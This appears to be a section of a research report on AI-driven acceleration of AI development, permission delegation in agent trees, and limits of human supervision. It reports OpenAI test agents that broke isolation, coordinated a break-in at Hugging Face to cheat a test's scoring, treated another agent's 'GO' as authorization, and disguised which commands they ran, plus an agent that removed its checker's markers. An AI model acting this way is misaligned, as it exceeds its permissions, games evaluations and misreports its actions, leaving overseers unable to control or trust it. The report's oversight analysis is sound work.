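The limit of five holds only as long as AI can't help with the other 20 days. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read proposed code changes, and found in a retrospective test that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Waiting for chips is harder to hand over to AI. But if AI also took over 10 of the 20 days and did that work ten times faster, the project would take 8 + 1 + 10 = 19 days. That is 5.3 times as fast as at the start, which is above the old limit.

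Anthropic's employees reported a 12-fold gain from AI, while the company's overall speed-up from AI was about 1.8 times. Under Amdahl's law, both figures can be true if the work the employees had in mind makes up about 48 percent of the company's work.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. In their model, it does if

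return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1 percent. They set it to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. For the last factor they use 6.5, which means a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

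The middle factor must then be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

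In the simple feedback model, 9 percent corresponds to an *r* a little under 0.6, so the pace would level off at somewhat more than twice what it would be without AI. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is similar, but the inputs are so uncertain that this may be a coincidence.

The conclusion that the loop falls short also depends on uncertain estimates. If the productivity gain was twofold rather than fourfold, the return would be only about 4 percent per point, and the loop would fall further short. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With everything else unchanged, this lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself.

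The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. For example, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's authors write in the note for METR that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A slower feedback loop also operates through funding. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but not in their calculation, so the total feedback may be stronger than they estimate.

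Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. His reasons include diminishing returns and OpenAI data showing that agents automate only short pieces of research. In September he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's November report has weakened that argument.

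His later *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had predicted. METR's finding concerns a different company and rests largely on benchmarks, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that models are improving faster on tests than on the work that would produce their successors, which would keep the feedback weak.

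Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose during the autumn. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published with the model, put it at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then arrived at 1.9. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's partly because it includes unreleased models, as Infobae explains, so the rise isn't itself evidence that progress is speeding up. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

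METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review. Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. The company has promised to publish its own analysis of its pace.

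The report has still changed some forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The same article puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. These informed judgements rest largely on the same few months of data.

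The loop probably doesn't sustain itself now, since it falls below the threshold in both calculations and people still make the most important contributions to model training. But the margin could be small, and the companies have not published the figures needed to measure it, such as their spending on running AI for research.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls. Good research judgement might not come from more computing power and data, or the supply of chips and electricity might run short. Anthropic considers this scenario unlikely, but expects large changes even if it happens, because most of the economy has barely begun to use today's models.

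In the second scenario, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading toward this scenario.

In the third, AI systems build their own successors. The pace of progress then depends on computing power and on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods, and people mostly oversee and verify the work.

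Only the third scenario is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense, but the second could also include a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because each researcher can direct much more work. But that increase in work per researcher alone supports only a one-time speed-up. If setting direction always takes people 5 percent of the original time, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a factor of 20, however good the models become at everything else.

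The next year or two should help distinguish these possibilities. If *r* is about 0.5, Anthropic's pace should level off at roughly twice its old rate, provided people and new chips continue to contribute as before. If *r* is above 1, the pace should soon be three or four times the old rate and still rising.

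## Permission and responsibility when agents instruct agents

In Anthropic's second scenario, people set the direction and AI does most of the work. Some agents must then act on the authority of a person who never instructs them directly. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a web shop's database. The agent starts a sub-agent to find unused tables, and that sub-agent starts another to delete them. The last agent destroys real data on another agent's instructions, which raises the question of what authorizes it to do so.

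The task, the permissions and the responsibility can all pass down an agent tree. The task is what an agent should do, permissions are what the systems around it let it do, and responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. When a manager asks a bookkeeper to pay a supplier, the bookkeeper usually gets all three, but in an agent tree they are easily separated. A sub-agent may have to update the live shop without the key it needs. Another may only have to count tables but hold its parent's database password, which lets it do things outside its task. The developer answers for both sub-agents, although she may not know that either exists.

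*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), similarly distinguishes delegating a task from just splitting it into pieces, arguing that delegation also assigns authority and responsibility.

### How permissions pass to a sub-agent

A harness can give a sub-agent all of its parent's permissions, give it a smaller set for its task, or make it ask before each risky act.

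| | The sub-agent that looks for unused tables | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | Can also delete tables and read customers' addresses | One misled sub-agent can do anything its parent could |
| Reduced set | Can read table names and the date of last use | Somebody has to know in advance what the task needs |
| Fresh approval | Can propose the deletion of a named table and wait | Work stops, and a busy person may approve without reading |

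The reduced set follows the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Tomašev and colleagues apply it at every step of a delegation and call the result privilege attenuation:

sub-agent's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ permissions the task needs

A sub-agent gets only permissions that its parent has and its own task needs. If every agent follows this rule, permissions can only shrink from parent to sub-agent, and an attacker who takes over an agent at the bottom of the chain gains very little.

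Some parents only delegate. The one in Ruan and colleagues' system, for example, has no tools of its own for files or the web. Read literally, the rule would stop such a parent from starting a sub-agent that can edit a file. To comply, the parent would need every permission that any agent below it needs, which would make it the most dangerous agent in the tree. The solution is to separate the right to use a permission from the right to grant it. Tomašev and colleagues propose "meta-permissions" that limit what an agent may hand on. They are mainly concerned with agents that can do a job well but can't judge whether another agent is fit to do it, and they suggest that an outside verifier approve the transfer in such cases. Meta-permissions would also let a parent grant the right to edit one folder without being able to edit anything itself.

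Permissions also have to describe what an agent can do, and a list of its tools often doesn't. For example, the exploring agent that Rombaut found in OpenCode can change files without an editing tool. A database account that can read only certain rows is a much firmer limit, because it applies whatever the model tries.

Even strict limits on each agent can allow a dangerous combination of permissions. For example, one sub-agent may be allowed to read customers' addresses and another to send email. Neither can leak the addresses alone, but together they can if the first one's report is included in the second one's instructions. Somebody therefore has to check the combined permissions of the whole tree of agents.

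### A hundred keys

Least privilege matters more as the tree gets wider. Suppose every agent with permission to deploy, meaning to put new code on the live site, has a 0.5 percent chance of deploying something wrongly during a job. With *n* such agents, the chance of at least one wrong deployment is

1 − 0.995^*n*

The risk is 1.5 percent for three agents and 39 percent for a hundred. If only one of the hundred needs to deploy, removing the other 99 agents' permission to do so brings the risk back to 0.5 percent without hindering the work.

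The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, either all hundred agents deploy wrongly or none do. The chance of any wrong deployment is then only 0.5 percent, but it would come with ninety-nine others. The average number of wrong deployments is 0.5 in both cases, so shared errors don't make giving more agents permission to deploy any safer. Least privilege reduces the number of agents that can deploy, not the number of deployments. If the job needs a hundred deployments, a single agent that makes them all has a hundred chances to get one wrong.

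Fresh approval deals with that case. If a reviewer catches nine wrong deployments in ten, the 39 percent falls to 4.9 percent. But if a hundred requests tire the reviewer so much that he catches half, it falls only to 22 percent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want approvals to depend on the stakes. Agents would have standing permission for routine acts that are easy to undo. They would get access to critical systems only when they need it and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

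Permissions also have to end. If a parent agent stops while a sub-agent is running in the background, the sub-agent may still hold a working key. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, suspicious behaviour triggers a "circuit breaker" that cancels active keys all along the chain. A simpler precaution is to issue keys that expire when the task ends.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to its own system folder, where it kept statistics. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save some of its output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy used the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds authority for one purpose and uses it on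 behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Agents are much easier to confuse than compilers, because almost any text they read might change what they do. Suppose the web shop has a parent agent that can pay refunds and a sub-agent that can only read customers' emails. A customer writes, "The manager has approved a full refund for order 1182." The sub-agent reports, "Order 1182: manager approved full refund," and the parent pays the refund.

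The sub-agent followed the rule of least privilege. It had no power to pay anyone, and it did nothing that its permissions forbade. But its summary left out that the claim came from the customer, so the parent used its own authority on behalf of a person who had none. An agent can become a confused deputy in this way without being compromised and without anyone acting maliciously. The customer might have misunderstood a phone call. Tomašev and colleagues describe the confused deputy more narrowly, as a compromised agent that malicious outsiders trick into misusing valid credentials.

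A more careful brief would help, such as one that includes an instruction to say who made each claim. A safer fix is to have the refund tool check for the manager's approval in a record that customers and agents can't write to, so that the refund no longer depends on whether the parent agent believes the manager approved it.

### Whose word counts

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the model still decides which instructions to follow. Developers train their models to give different weight to text from different sources. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals that build products on Claude) and users. They generally receive trust in that order. A party's status depends on its role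 in the conversation, so an AI system can be a principal too.

When a Claude agent directs Claude sub-agents, it is their operator or user, so they should give its instructions the same weight as those of a person in that role. They should still refuse if it asks for something seriously harmful, as Claude should with any operator. A sub-agent's output is what Anthropic calls a conversational input, like a web page or a search result, so the parent should treat any instructions in it as information rather than commands.

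OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also ranks instructions by source. In its 2025 editions, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, although a message from someone with authority can give them some. A sub-agent's report returned as a tool result would therefore be information rather than an instruction under OpenAI's rules too.

Both sets of rules depend on the model being able to tell where a text came from. This is a weakness when a sub-agent works in the background, because its report can arrive as a user message. A harness that delivers reports this way needs to label them clearly. The rules also wouldn't have prevented the refund, because the parent acted on false information in the email rather than on an order.

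*Claude's Constitution* leaves some relationships between agents unclear. For example, a main agent might start a planner, an implementer and a reviewer as a team. The main agent is the implementer's principal, but the planner is only another agent in the conversation. The implementer doesn't have to follow the planner's instructions unless the main agent has put the planner in charge. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the document more broadly for not really considering communication between agents and between models. That is a little harsh, because the passage on sub-agents settles the most common case. But the passage is only a few sentences long, and Anthropic expects to publish more detailed guidance on such settings.

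### An approval that arrives second-hand

The hardest cases arise when an agent reports that it has received permission. Suppose a user writes "clear out the old exports, but keep anything we need for taxes". The harness later summarises the conversation and drops the second half of the sentence. The parent then tells a sub-agent that the user has approved deleting a folder of old customer data. The sub-agent can delete files permanently but can't contact the user. The parent is honestly reporting a broader approval than the user gave.

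The parent is the sub-agent's principal, so its instruction carries weight, but the approval has to come from the user. Anthropic's guidance covers a similar case. If a user's message includes unverified text attributed to the operator, Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it would trust the user. By analogy, the sub-agent should treat the parent's statement as a report that an approval exists, which is only as reliable as the parent.

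This parent has authority over the data only because the human gave it some, and it can't pass on more than it got. The analogy with operators is imperfect because operators rank above users, so one could argue that a parent in the operator's role needs no approval from a user. But Anthropic applies the same limit to operators, who can't grant users more trust than they have themselves.

A sub-agent also needs less evidence to follow a reported restriction than a reported approval. If the parent had said that the user forbids all deletions, the sub-agent could simply obey, since Anthropic asks Claude to be less suspicious of unverified instructions that make it more cautious. Obeying a mistaken ban wastes some disk space, whereas records deleted because of a mistaken approval can be lost permanently.

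A rough calculation shows how reliable the report would have to be. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check with the user through the parent, and a wrong deletion costs a 40-hour week of work, or 2,400 minutes. Going ahead without checking makes sense only if the chance of a mistake is below

10 / 2,400 ≈ 0.4 percent

Fewer than one in 240 such reports could be wrong, and summaries of conversations seem unlikely to be that reliable. If the sub-agent can instead move the folder somewhere it can be recovered from, a mistake might also take only ten minutes to fix, so the sub-agent can go ahead without asking.

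The sub-agent should therefore make the folder recoverable, finish the rest of the task, and tell the parent that permanent deletion needs the user's confirmation. This may annoy a user who did approve everything. A better harness would show the user the exact list of files, record the answer, and have the deletion tool check that record. The approval would then reach the sub-agent as a permission, so no agent would have to paraphrase it.

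### The requirements of Intelligent AI Delegation

Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets, much larger than one company's agent tree, in which agents with different owners bid for work, hire one another and sometimes hire people. Their framework has five requirements, some of which today's agent trees partly meet.

| Requirement | What it means | In the agent trees described so far |
|---|---|---|
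| Dynamic assessment | The delegator keeps track of the other agent's budget, workload, full or empty context window, and further delegations | Mostly missing, since many parents see only a final report |
| Adaptive execution | The delegator can change the plan or switch to another agent partway through | Partly present; a Codex parent can redirect or close a sub-agent |
| Structural transparency | Records show who did what, so that people can tell incompetence from malice | Partly present; OpenHands logs each delegation with all other actions |
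| Scalable market coordination | Agents find one another through bids and reputations | Unnecessary within one company |
| Systemic resilience | Roles and permissions have strict limits, and one fault can't bring everything down | Weak where every agent runs the same model |

They also propose "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent has to split the task further until each piece fits an available check, such as a set of tests. This is good advice for much of programming. But some tasks, such as choosing a tone for the shop's emails, can't be made checkable by splitting them, and the framework leaves those partly to people. Checks on the pieces can also miss faults between them, as with the prices in cents and the delivery fee in dollars.

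Suppose agent A hires agent B, which hires agent C. B checks C's work and signs a statement about it. A then checks B's own work and verifies that B properly checked C's. If C's work causes A a loss, A holds B liable under their contract, even if the fault was C's, and B seeks compensation from C.

Chains of human contractors often work this way, and it spares A from inspecting everyone. But a signature proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true. If B and C are copies of one model, B may approve exactly the errors it would have made itself. An agent also has no money of its own to compensate anyone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents post a financial bond before starting, but some person or company has to supply the money. When A, B and C all belong to the web shop, the shop is at both ends of the chain of liability.

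Long chains also create gaps in responsibility, because nobody can expect a user to inspect an agent several levels down. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. Accepting liability works like insurance and needs a company that can pay. The obvious time to ask for renewed authority is just before an irreversible act.

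A different gap appears when tasks that are harmless separately cause harm together. Someone with a criminal aim can split the work into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different agent. Each sub-agent may then have a legitimate task, the right permissions and no reason to refuse. Only the agent or person that put the plan together could have seen the aim, so it makes little sense to hold the sub-agents' separate owners equally responsible.

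The framework is a proposal, and its inventors report no experiment in which it made delegation safer. They accept that its checks take time and money and should be skipped for small tasks. But a company could adopt its advice on permissions now, without the market mechanisms.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, uses the term "singular governance" for cases where one organisation governs every agent and can reach the whole system. That organisation can at least switch everything off. Once its agents deal with those of suppliers and customers, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. A shop that cancels its own agent's key, for example, still can't recall an order that a supplier's agent has already passed on.

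### Naming a person who answers for the agents

Rules on AI oversight mostly assume that a person can step in. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it.

In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to define who oversees their AI systems. Its safety suggestions include being able to shut a system down or have a person intervene. According to an article in the National Law Review, this approach works only if the overseers understand the system, tests show how it will behave in use, and a person is involved at a point where intervening can still make a difference.

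An agent tree puts most strain on the last of these. The developer who asks for a tidier database is involved only at the start, before any agent has proposed a deletion, and at the end, after the tables are gone. She can override the final report, but that won't restore the data.

The article proposes borrowing from financial regulation. Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients, must name the individuals who supervise their staff and automated systems. If a trading algorithm malfunctions, the firm can't avoid liability by blaming the software. Similarly, a company that runs a highly autonomous AI system would name a senior person to answer for the system's conduct. That person would need the authority to pause or restrict it and enough understanding to know when to do so. The company would also write down how it monitors the system, when it refers activity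 to a person, and who that person is.

The more independently a system can act, the heavier these duties would be. Ordinary oversight would almost be enough for an AI that writes email drafts, but one that can change its own code would need close supervision and written records. The article also suggests that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Applied to recursion in development, this requirement would cover changes as different as a new set of weights and the notes Claude Code saves between sessions, so a workable rule would have to set a threshold for requiring approval.

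The proposal is attractive because regulators wouldn't need to understand every model. Each model would have one person with a strong reason to understand it and to act before something went wrong. Without such a person, the developer can blame the harness, the harness team can blame the model, and the manager can say that nobody told him about the sub-agents.

However, a named person who can't really see the work may carry the blame without any control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to delegation chains merely to absorb liability. A supervisor who reads only the root agent's report would be in that position if a sub-agent three levels down deleted the wrong table. The comparison with finance also has limits. A trading algorithm does one kind of thing,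 and a firm can limit the size of its orders. A general agent with a command line can do far more kinds of damage, and its supervisor can't list them all in advance.

This objection counts against naming a person who lacks power, and the proposal does require that the person have the authority to pause the system. But that authority helps only if she learns of the problem in time. For fast-moving agents, it is more useful to let her decide beforehand which agents may delete, deploy or pay, and which of those acts need a fresh approval. She can do this without watching every step. If she can refuse to give a hundred agents access to the live site, she can fairly be held responsible for a wrong deployment. If the company gives them access over her objection, whoever overruled her should be responsible.

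## Which assumptions of human supervision still hold

A supervisor who has decided which agents may delete, deploy or pay still has to find out whether they are doing the right thing. AutoGPT's user did this by reading each proposed command before approving it. That way of supervising AI rests on five assumptions:

1. A person can see what the system does.
2. The person can understand it.
3. The person can keep pace with it.
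4. The person can stop it in time.
5. The person deals with one system at a time.

All five assumptions were roughly true of AutoGPT, and of a chatbot whose suggestions a programmer copied by hand. Agent trees mainly weaken the assumptions about pace and about dealing with one system at a time, while AI-written code for building AI mainly weakens the one about understanding.

### Seeing and understanding

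People can usually find out what happened in an agent tree if they look, because a harness can save every agent's tool calls. But the developer who asked for a tidier database normally reads only the root agent's report.

AI-written code is easier to inspect because every proposed change is text, and version control shows exactly which lines differ. But a reviewer can still miss what those lines do. A three-line change that drops one kind of example from the training data may look harmless until its effect appears in a model's behavior weeks later.

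Both commands and code are now harder for a human supervisor to understand. "Delete the table orders_2019" is a clear command, but whether it is right depends on what another sub-agent learned about the programs that use the table. With code, a programmer used to understand a change partly because she had written it, and a reviewer could ask her about it. One employee quoted by Anthropic describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a real loss, because this employee is the person a reviewer would ask, though a single remark doesn't show how common the problem is.

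### The attention budget

Suppose 100 agents each take 20 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to check one action. Checking everything then takes

100 × 20 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

of human attention for every hour the agents run. The company would need 17 people who check without a break, and one person can keep up with only six agents. Reading faster doesn't solve the problem, because even at 10 seconds per check the work takes 5.6 hours an hour. Thirty seconds is also far too short for some actions, such as deleting a table.

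Anyone who runs a hundred agents therefore checks only part of what they do. There are four usual ways to choose that part.

| Response | Attention needed per hour | What the supervisor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve only risky acts | 8 minutes, if 0.8 percent of acts need approval | Control over acts that nobody classed as risky |
| Check a random 5 percent | 50 minutes | Most one-off mistakes |
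| Review finished results | 1 hour, for 20 results at 3 minutes each | The chance to prevent harm along the way |
| Set goals and tests | Almost none while the agents run | Any view of the work except through the tests |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through the company's public API are irreversible. In the example, that is 16 actions an hour. A reviewer should probably spend more than 30 seconds on each, and at five minutes each, an hour's irreversible actions would take 80 minutes to review. The approach also depends on a rule or a model to pick out the risky actions. If it misses one in ten, about 13 irreversible actions go ahead without approval in an eight-hour day.

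Random checks work well for mistakes that agents repeat. Reviewers who check a random 5 percent of actions have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of seeing a mistake at least once if it occurs 20 times. If it occurs only once, they have a 5 percent chance of seeing it, and only after it has caused harm.

The row for results assumes that each agent finishes a job every five hours, so each result covers 100 actions. Three minutes may be enough to see that a web page loads, but not that the agent copied customers' addresses to a public folder while building it. Checking goals and tests takes the least attention, and mistakes in them carry the most risk. For example, the self-editing agent scored full marks by removing the markers its checker relied on.

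A supervisor can combine these responses. Approving risky acts and checking a 5 percent sample would together take 58 minutes an hour, so one person could just about do both but would have almost no time to think about anything else.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic studied millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

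Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every action to watching and stepping in, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. A user who approves each action can decline a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise after a switch to automatic approval even if the user paid less attention. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. Nobody knows how many of the 91 percent of turns that users did not interrupt needed an interruption.

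The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In 32 percent of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone.

Watching an agent work is practical when turns are short, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But few people will watch a screen attentively through the longest turns. By January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier.

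People were also less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Claude classified each tool call on its own, without access to later reviews in customers' own systems, so the true figures may be higher. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These questions help when the model recognizes that it is unsure, but they don't catch mistakes it is confident about.

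Among Anthropic's staff, the number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Supervisors who step in less are therefore not necessarily neglecting their job. But these Claude Code figures come from interactive sessions with a person at the keyboard, so they are weak evidence about a workflow that runs a hundred sub-agents in the background while the user does something else.

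### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as its engineers began merging eight times as much code. If they used to spend an hour a day reviewing each other's changes, reviewing at the same speed and with the same care would now take eight hours. They have to read less closely, leave some changes unread or pass some of the reading to an AI reviewer.

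The best measurements of this come from a different company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI. The firm measured output in pull requests (proposed sets of changes to the code) and reached the goal ten months later.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
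|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 later, because the firm also had more active developers. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers did more work than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

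The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the lost human review was unnecessary. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, people may never have caught much, or the faults may still be in the code, undetected. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, so the revert rate misses code that works today but will be hard to change next year. Three times as many changes also introduce three times as many faults, even if the error rate stays constant.

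The merge rate is even less informative. The share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9 to 15 percent, though He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat. More importantly, the firm had begun to approve some changes automatically, so passing review no longer always meant that a person had approved the change.

Reviewers did check AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9 percent more comments from humans and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merging. The problem was more probably that people had too little time to review code of any kind.

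*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code that builds AI, using public repositories from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable in the data, so AI can't explain the whole difference. Companies keep much of their most important code private, and its review rate could be higher or lower.

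### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had told them to. METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test would score them, so that they could cheat.

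The chronology comes from OpenAI, whose technical report describes several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Nothing that ended the behavior |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
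| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Staff took the service offline, made fixes and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
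| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It told Hugging Face and went public a day later |

The attack had begun on 11 July, so OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. The victim noticed first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. METR's agreement with the company excluded reviewing the quality of that response, so this part relies on OpenAI's own account.

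On 27 June, people could see the activity, had traced it to the right test, and had the power to stop it, but they did not understand how serious it was. More alerts would not have helped much if staff had judged each one the same way.

The assumption that humans supervise one system at a time failed completely. OpenAI had started the agents separately, but they formed something like an agent tree that nobody had designed. METR estimates that one agent sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their work. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that traced back to that one agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, so a supervisor who looked at only one of them might have seen just a failed test.

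Agents also accepted messages from other agents in place of human approval. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after noting in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

Random checks might have worked well here. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 that exchanged messages made up 4 percent. A random sample of 100 would have had only about a 2 percent chance (0.96^100) of missing them all. In the first few hours, when just over 50 agents had joined, the same sample would have had about a 15 percent chance of including at least one. Someone would still have had to find the relevant passages in very long records and recognize what they meant.

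OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is an unusually favorable test, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this incident.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had seen a reason to stop it. Even at 20 actions an hour each, 700 agents could still take 7,000 actions in those 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually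 wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

Stopping a model can also be harder than stopping an agent. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. Similarly, a company can undo a faulty AI-written change to its training program in minutes, but the models it has already trained with that program keep their weights.

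People struggled to understand what had happened even afterwards, when they had the records. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At an average of just one million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often with large nested trees of sub-agents, to read the transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

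In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they weaken the assumption that a person who can read an agent's log can see what the agent did.

### Goals, rubber stamps and slower work

One response is to supervise goals and results instead of every step, as managers come to do with junior colleagues. Anthropic says its engineers can already give Claude a goal without specifying a method. The Bun port shows that this can work well when good tests exist.

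The July incident shows both the danger and the value of supervising goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and METR found that some tasks were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or report that a task is broken. Checking the goals might have prevented more trouble than reading thousands of individual actions. But only some of the agents in July objected to bad instructions, whereas a manager can usually count on staff to do so.

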